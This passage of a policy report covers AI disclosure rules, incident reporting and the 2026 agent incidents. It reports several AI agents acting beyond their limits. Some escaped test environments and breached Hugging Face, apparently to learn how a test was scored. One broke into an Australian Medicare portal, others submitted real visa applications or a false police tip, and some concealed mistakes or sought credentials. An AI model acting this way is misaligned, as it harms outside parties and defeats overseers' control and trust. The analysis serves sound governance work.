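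This format suited models that did one job. A chatbot can write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so no single table of error rates describes it. Developers turned to longer system cards, which also cover the filters and other safeguards around a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave readers more information about dangers than the 2019 design would have, including dangerous answers from an early version printed beside safer ones from the released version. But OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety, so readers learned less about how the model was built than they would have under the 2019 design.

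### Three cards from 2025

Anthropic's Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in the spring of 2025. Their cards covered similar dangers but reported the results on different scales.

| | Claude 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers tested | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | The same | The same |
| Scale | Numbered "AI Safety Levels" | "High" and "Critical" thresholds | "Critical Capability Levels" |
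| Overall result | Level 3 safeguards for the larger model, as a precaution | Below "High" for every danger | No critical level reached, but an early warning on cyberattacks |

Nobody has published a conversion between these scales, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's Level 3 or OpenAI's "High" is more alarming.

The tests behind the ratings also differed. In one of Anthropic's tests, volunteers planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. OpenAI graded o3's written answers to questions about the stages of making such a weapon. Google published its card some weeks after the model became available, and the card contained mostly conclusions.

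Scores on the same test may not be comparable. Many developers report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. OpenAI tested o3 on only 477 of them because the other 23 did not work on its computers, while Anthropic used all 500. A model that solved 340 of the 477 and would have failed the other 23 would score 71% by OpenAI's method and 68% by Anthropic's. Both companies disclosed how they ran the test, so a careful reader could adjust for the difference, as an analyst can adjust for depreciation when companies disclose their accounting policies.

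### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have been measuring voluntary disclosure since 2023. They list 100 facts that a developer could disclose, gather what each company has revealed, and give a point for each fact disclosed in enough detail (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). One of the original questions was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays the people who prepare its data (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues).

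| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

In the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies together disclosed 82 of the 100 items, but no single company disclosed more than 54. Most of the information that companies withheld had therefore been published by a competitor. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to fill in a report, and each company revealed an average of 16.6 previously undisclosed items. Sending companies a common form and promising to publish the scores produced a large improvement in seven months.

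The improvement did not last, but the 17-point fall in the average score, to 41, exaggerates the decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the questions and made several stricter. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. This comparison is rough because five of the companies from 2024 had dropped out.

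Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and Meta's transparency score dropped from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on industry-wide incentives.

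Customers seem to give developers some incentive to disclose. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers can ask questions before signing a contract, much as the New York Stock Exchange could before listing a company's shares. The largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

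The index also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This gap affects every score in every card, because a model that has seen a test's questions during training may score well from memory instead of ability.

### The European rules

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no specific duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added detailed ones in 2023, after ChatGPT's popularity, rather than a disaster, had drawn attention to such models. Lawmakers also had a template in the 2023 index, which influenced the Act's transparency requirements, according to Wan and colleagues. The Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

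Developers must keep technical documentation, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a standard template, the Model Documentation Form. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a simple way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The form covers the model's architecture, size, licences, intended uses, training method and data sources, as well as the computing power and energy used to train it. It marks which items are for the Commission's AI Office, which for national regulators, and which for companies that build products on the model. Developers do not have to publish the form.

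The public does get a summary of the training data. In July 2025, the Commission issued a template that asks developers to describe the public datasets, licensed material, user data and synthetic data they used. Developers must also list the most heavily scraped websites, generally the top 10% by volume. Shen and colleagues note that the rules specify what to disclose and where to post it, and that from August 2026 the Commission could fine companies that fail to comply.

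Developers of the most powerful models must also report any "serious incident" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

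The code adds deadlines for a first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to fifteen for serious damage to property. It allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Commission has also said such breaches count, but in guidance that isn't binding. Companies could therefore dispute whether they must report cases such as the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

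### How three states passed laws without a crisis

California's SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill on advanced AI. Newsom also convened a group of experts that year, and an analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a much narrower bill that put the group's June 2025 report into effect. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States.

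New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed the changes she had negotiated with lawmakers, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act follows California's text closely, often word for word.

Illinois came last. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face breach. But LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the legislature had passed the bill by May 29, so its wording could not have been a response to the breach.

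Supporters of the Illinois bill did point to harm that had already occurred. According to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), its House sponsor cited a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and the use of AI in an attack on a water utility. These events may have won the bill some support, but most of its provisions came from the California and New York laws.

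The laws probably passed without a crisis because the largest companies had little reason to fight them. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. OpenAI preferred a federal law but told senators that the three states together could set a national direction, which suits a company that wants to avoid conflicting state rules. The stricter SB 1047 did not become law. Without a crisis, reformers got a version that the industry could accept, as happened with the drug bills of the 1930s.

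### Who must publish what

The three laws cover the same companies. A "frontier developer" is one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later training that modifies the model. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its tests for catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework.

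Large developers must also publish that framework, which explains how they decide that a model is dangerous, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they respond to incidents. They must review it every year and justify any important change within 30 days. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks of using their models internally.

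| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025, and amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
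| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |

The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't finished investigating. New York has a similar rule.

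### Which incidents count

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline, and it is nearly identical in the three states. The text of California's law, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
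- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

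Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's network, copies customer records and causes $5 million in damage. Nobody is hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion, and nobody has gained access to the model's weights. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived the developer and the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. These laws also wouldn't require a report if a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody was killed or injured.

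Only the fourth kind of incident covers near misses. The laws therefore differ from aviation reporting, where most of the useful information comes from flights that landed safely. Lawmakers had a reason to set a high threshold, because a duty to report every odd action by an agent would overwhelm a small state office with trivial cases. But the threshold could leave the office with no reports at all. In November 2026 Fischer and Presta judged that no known escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition.

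The incident reports are short. A developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it in plain language, and the states' reporting systems must also record whether it involved internal use of a model. There are no standard categories for cause or severity. In aviation, NASA's analysts solve this problem by converting pilots' accounts into a common set of terms, but none of the state laws sets up a comparable process. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

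### A duty to publish without a common format

California's legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same phrase. Both states' laws made disclosure mandatory without standardizing the important parts. The seven basic items are easy to compare but contain little information about safety. The laws do not specify any tests, scale or layout for the safety summaries. Each developer sets its own thresholds for danger and can meet the requirement with a system card. Alder and Birch, the imaginary developers whose refusal rates could not be compared, could both comply without changing how they test.

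Illinois went slightly further by requiring the safety summaries in a machine-readable format. This will help researchers collect them, but the summaries may still contain different measurements.

Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which WTTW describes as the first such requirement in the country. The auditor checks whether a developer has obeyed the law, which includes following its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, wanted more outside evaluation. He noted that a developer could promise four precautions, take all four, pass the audit and still release something dangerous. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted less outside evaluation and objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements because there were no national standards, the same lack that Wisor was describing.

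Europe has done more to fix a format, but much of the result is private.

| Document | Public | Common format |
|---|---|---|
| EU model documentation form | No | Yes |
| EU summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| State transparency reports | Yes | Only for the seven basic items |
| State incident reports | No | A few basic fields |

Only the training-data summary is both public and in a common format, and it does not say how a model behaves.

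One argument for leaving the format open is that tests of AI models go out of date quickly. A law that named particular tests in 2025 might have forced developers to keep reporting scores that no longer distinguished one model from another. The rules for early genetic engineering dealt with a similar problem by letting the National Institutes of Health revise its containment levels as scientists learned more. California has adopted part of this approach. From 2027, its technology department must review each year whether the law still covers the right models and companies, but the review does not include the format of their reports.

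### Three fallacies in rules on training data

A common format may still contain the wrong information. Shen and colleagues identify three mistaken assumptions in rules on training data. They draw mainly on the EU's rules and on AB 2013, a 2024 California law that requires developers to post summaries of the data used to train generative AI systems.

The assumption that required disclosures serve their stated goal may be wrong. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their data includes copyrighted material. A novelist can't learn from a "yes" whether a company used her book, since nearly every large dataset includes some copyrighted work. She would need a way to search the data for her book, which no current rule requires. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between disclosure and goal the specification gap.

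Companies may not comply with California's AB 2013 just because it is the law. It names no agency to enforce it, and penalties under the state's unfair competition law reach only $2,500 per violation, compared with as much as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act. A full disclosure could also help copyright owners sue, so a developer may find it cheaper to break the disclosure rule. Disclosures are also hard to check. A model can learn from a document without ever repeating it, so outsiders can't reliably work out what is in the training data by questioning the model. Nutrition labels had a similar enforcement problem, and their vitamin figures were often wrong when officials tested them.

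The last assumption is that published information will change what companies do or what the public understands. It often doesn't, because many people find mandatory disclosures confusing or never read them. AB 2013 makes this worse by letting developers post their summaries in any format. California's earlier privacy disclosures had no standard format either, and critics called them "functionally useless".

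The EU's rules have stronger enforcement than AB 2013, and their template gives readers a fixed place to look. But the rules still do not require enough detail for a novelist to search for her book.

### The case for accounting-style standards

In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) proposed modeling AI disclosure on financial reporting, with an AI equivalent of generally accepted accounting principles. An independent body would write the standards, a regulator would make companies follow them, and auditors would check the results. O'Reilly wrote that "we shouldn't wait to regulate these systems until they have run amok." He later set up the AI Disclosures Project with the economist Ilan Strauss to develop the idea.

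O'Reilly bases his argument on the history of accounting. Medieval merchants devised its methods to manage their own businesses, and regulators much later made companies share the results. AI developers also measure their systems constantly, for example to catch misuse and to see whether safeguards work. O'Reilly proposes that they agree on a set of these internal measures and report them regularly. Companies would then disclose figures they already need, and regulators would not have to invent measures that sound plausible but don't work. In a later essay, which the project reposted in *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025), he added that companies should register their AI systems. He also expected investors and customers to provide more scrutiny than any single government agency could.

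The history of American accounting supports O'Reilly's case for a standards body, but it gives less support for leaving the work to the industry. Accountants controlled the standards for decades and still let companies measure profit in different ways. AI developers that chose their own measures would be tempted to pick flattering ones.

Nearly everything accountants recorded was already in money, and climate reporting could use tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI safety has no common unit, so a refusal rate, a score on a software test and the result of a weapons-planning trial cannot be added together.

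In August 2025 the project conceded that it "didn't get very far initially" because it struggled to find a standard language for such a young technology. It has since turned to the logs and monitoring records that companies keep to run their systems. Companies need those records to be accurate, which makes them a promising basis for audits. But each company designs its logs for its own engineers, so people would still have to agree on what to record and how to define it.

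## The 2026 AI agent incidents and the reporting rules that followed

In October 2026 three federal agencies tried to define what it means for an AI agent to exceed its limits. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. By then the public knew that several agents had broken into other organisations' systems, or contacted outsiders without permission, while their developers were training or testing them. The harm was limited, but these events count as a mild crisis because they became public and politicians reacted. By early December the United States had official terms for such events but still no federal law that clearly required developers to report them.

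### How the incidents became known

Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models, reported a security breach in mid-July. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own unreleased models had caused the breach during a test of their hacking skills. The public therefore first heard of the breach from the victim. Two days later, Combs reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) that people were already asking OpenAI for more details and that the FBI had declined to comment.

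OpenAI published a much fuller account on August 26, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a separate technical report. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate and worked together on the attack. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that in the preceding weeks the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI already had the warnings it needed, whereas before the crash of TWA Flight 514, pilots at one airline lacked a warning that another airline had.

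The breach of an Australian government website took longer to become public. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

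OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. The company did not tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

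The email was fairly informative. It outlined how the model had got in and what it had read, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". But it called the matter a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher reporting a bug might. A busy official might not have realised at once that an AI agent had already used the flaw to break in.

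Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026) and that an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). On September 28, OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of parliament in person (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

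Google was no quicker to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months and told the public only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

Anthropic's cases involved less hacking and more confusion between a test and the real world. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and published it in October. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed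 in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

None of these cases became public through a mandatory report. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the AI governance think tank, the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers and the companies their agents had breached.

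### Delays that a deadline cannot reach

A report can be late because the developer has not noticed the incident, because it has noticed but said nothing, or because the recipient does not act on the news:

Total delay = time to discovery + time to notification + time for the recipient to act

The Medicare breach took up to 54 days to discover and at least 29 more to report. Officials then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office, bringing the total to 92 days.

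A legal deadline that starts at discovery shortens only the middle part of the delay, between discovery and reporting. If OpenAI had reported the breach within 72 hours of August 12, as New York and Illinois will require for the incidents their laws cover, Services Australia would have known 26 days sooner, but the breach would already have been 57 days old. In Philadelphia, too, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong.

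Such a deadline also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its old runs. A company that never did so would find and report fewer incidents, so it could appear both safer and better at meeting the deadline. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require developers to monitor their agents and review their past activity.

### How the existing rules performed

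California's law on frontier AI had been in force for more than six months when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. State officials said the breach did not meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. The law addresses loss of control over AI, but it defines an incident so narrowly that the attack led to no report under it.

OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office, as Herbosch notes, although lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required it to. When the law is unclear and the fines are large, a company may decide that reporting is safer, but an unclear duty is less likely to produce a good report. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

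By mid-October the European Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act would not apply to most of the 2026 incidents, which happened during training and testing. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

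Before the incidents, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to tell each other confidentially about security flaws, attempts to tamper with their models, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they put the agreement into practice. An agent that breaks out by itself also fits awkwardly into those categories, since nobody is attacking the model.

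### What each response could compel

The main responses came within three months of the Hugging Face breach, but few of them could force a developer to do anything.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| August 26 | Outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach | None, since OpenAI agreed to it |
| September 16 | OpenAI's deadlines for disclosing incidents | Company policy |
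| September 29 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment |
| Around October 9 | Federal task force's demand for immediate disclosure | No clear federal law behind it |
| By mid-October | EU inquiry | Binding law, with possible fines |
| October 16 | Ten federal practices for AI incidents | Voluntary guidance |

Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the August investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, more than stealing the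 answers.

An outside account of the agents' behaviour came out on the same day as OpenAI's own, which is rare in any industry. But OpenAI could have refused the investigators entry, whereas an airline cannot refuse the National Transportation Safety Board. The investigators also relied on AI, using an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this could weaken their investigation. GovAI thinks such voluntary inquiries produced concrete lessons but were too limited to answer some important questions.

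OpenAI set its own deadlines three weeks later, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. Employees who want a case published can appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers disagree.

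The slowest track will generally apply to complex cases involving outsiders, which would include both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. Some of this delay is justified because publishing details of a flaw before the victim has fixed it could invite more attacks. But the victim still needs to be told quickly. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, which would have helped in Australia if the company had sent one to the right office.

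OpenAI published six cases with the new policy, the oldest from the previous October. They included models concealing mistakes, looking for login credentials they had no permission to use, and uploading files to public websites. By October 16 it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A high total may be a sign of openness, as with reported hospital errors. Kai Chen, who helps lead OpenAI's alignment research, told Axios that there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards", and hoped the company's reports would inform one.

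### The accord and the task force

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. According to Fischer and Presta, the signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits. The accord had a precedent in the promises leading AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, but the incidents gave the companies and the government a more specific problem to address.

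In early October President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic published its cases, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. At the end of November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts, so the task force's demand was more a White House expectation than a legal duty.

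Even a clear statute can take years to produce reports. In 2022 Congress ordered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026. Meanwhile, CISA added fields based on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, to its existing form. The common format is thus developing ahead of the mandate, the reverse of what happened in securities. But the law applies to the organisations that suffer an incident, so it would not require an AI developer to report that its agent had broken into a power company.

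### Defining a control incident

The day after the task force met, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It recommends ten practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** limit what agents can reach, and train staff to respond when something goes wrong.
- **Detect:** watch for unexpected activity, and make sure that agents cannot disable the monitors.
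- **Respond:** keep and analyse the evidence, and shut the activity down.
- **Recover:** check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
- **Report:** work with the affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public.

The definitions may prove the most useful part. As recently as July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The three agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These policies, controls or measures count only if the operator imposed them to define the task or to keep humans in charge. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable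 or imminent risk of doing so."

Under this definition, an incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. It can also count without any hacking, for example when an agent makes a payment or contacts an outsider without permission. Anthropic's visa applications would probably qualify. Misbehavior caused by an attacker's hidden instructions does not count, because somebody told the agent to act that way. The definition is much wider than those in state law, which mostly require death, injury or catastrophe.

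The definition is still loose enough that developers could classify the same event differently and all say they had followed the guidance. For example, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal had earlier tried and failed to get non-public data from the health institute. One developer might call that attempt a near miss because the institute's security held. Another might call it a control incident because the agent had already gone beyond an implicit limit on its task. A third might decide that a failed attempt was not "significant" and record nothing.

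A common severity score would help, but NIST, NSA and CISA list one as future work. For now they advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scores. They also say some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity, so companies that score severity differently may follow different practices. They leave for later how to test safety controls with AI attackers when critical systems could be at risk. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists further unfinished work on collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and dividing responsibility between developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

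NIST had held that workshop on May 14, two months before the Hugging Face breach became public, and more than 400 people took part. The White House had asked for the work in its 2025 AI plan. The agencies could publish guidance within three months of the breach partly because they already had specialists, a general framework for cybersecurity incidents and a list of what was missing from it. They did not yet have a finished reporting template.

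### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief a month before the federal guidance. GovAI recommends that lawmakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible
- specify what data developers must preserve
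- try out safe harbors that encourage early and candid reports
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

The federal practices overlap with several of GovAI's recommendations, including those on near misses, incidents during testing and preserving evidence. The main difference is that GovAI wants legal requirements. Its recommendation on tracing agents applies to the Hugging Face case, in which the public learned of a breach several days before it learned whose models were responsible.

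Requiring companies to report near misses is the boldest proposal, because medicine and aviation mostly keep such reporting voluntary. A regulator can't easily catch a pilot who doesn't report descending too low, but an AI agent leaves a record of its actions. If developers had to preserve those records, an auditor could check them for near misses that a company had failed to report. Compulsory reporting may therefore suit AI better than it suits aviation, but only if lawmakers also adopt the rule on preserving data.

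The number of reports could become a problem. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and if one run in a million produced a near miss, every billion runs would produce a thousand reports. Lawmakers would need to set a severity threshold, or a common format that lets developers report minor cases in bulk.

### State regulators and Congress

New York could settle some of these details without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. The department could, for example, design a standard form or explain how it would treat a break-in that hurt nobody. It would have less freedom to demand reports of incidents outside the Act's definition. Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, and Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has strengthened the case for it.

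Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
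| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies, and makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions against others |

These proposals go well beyond disclosure, much as Senator Kefauver's drug bill combined better information with price controls. A narrower bill on incident reporting might meet less resistance. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so they do not offer companies the single national rule that won over paint makers and food companies. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws, but promised to rewrite that part after safety groups criticised it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

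### Anthropic's stock-market filing

Securities law is a separate route to disclosure and is already binding. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration statement for its first public sale of shares. The filing disclosed that the company's model Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). No AI law required Anthropic to publish that figure, although readers can learn a good deal from it about how far the company relies on its own models.

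A registration statement also has stronger enforcement behind it than a system card. Investors who lose money can sue if the registration statement contains a serious misstatement or omits something important, so a company has reason to mention risks it might prefer not to discuss.

But the law covers what matters to investors, and many control incidents do not matter to them. Suppose an agent causes $5 million in damage and its developer has annual revenue of $50 billion. The damage is 0.01% of revenue, so the developer's lawyers could reasonably leave it out of the company's filings. They might add a general warning that the company's models sometimes act in unexpected ways, but that would be true of every competitor too. Google's parent company has filed reports with the SEC for years, yet it took a newspaper's inquiry for the public to learn that Gemini had hacked three companies.

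### The case against binding rules

President Trump's main argument against strict rules is competition with China. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

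Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in November that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, raised a different objection, calling the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). His objection resembles Romano's point that costly rules can protect large banks.

Both objections apply more to approving and blocking models than to reporting incidents. A developer can report a break-in without slowing its research much, and the state laws place their heaviest duties on large developers. The objections would be stronger against a rule that required small companies to log and classify every near miss.

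There is also a practical argument for waiting. The three agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out their practices, so a law passed in 2026 might lock in definitions that soon look wrong. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts say basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. On that view, the urgent task is better security, and new reporting rules could distract from it. But outsiders know that these precautions were missing largely because of the published reports. Lawmakers could also make reporting compulsory and let an agency revise the definitions.

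### Reports as evidence in court

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that the same facts could help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. A company that expects a lawsuit may therefore let its lawyers write the report, and they will tend to leave out the parts other developers could learn the most from.

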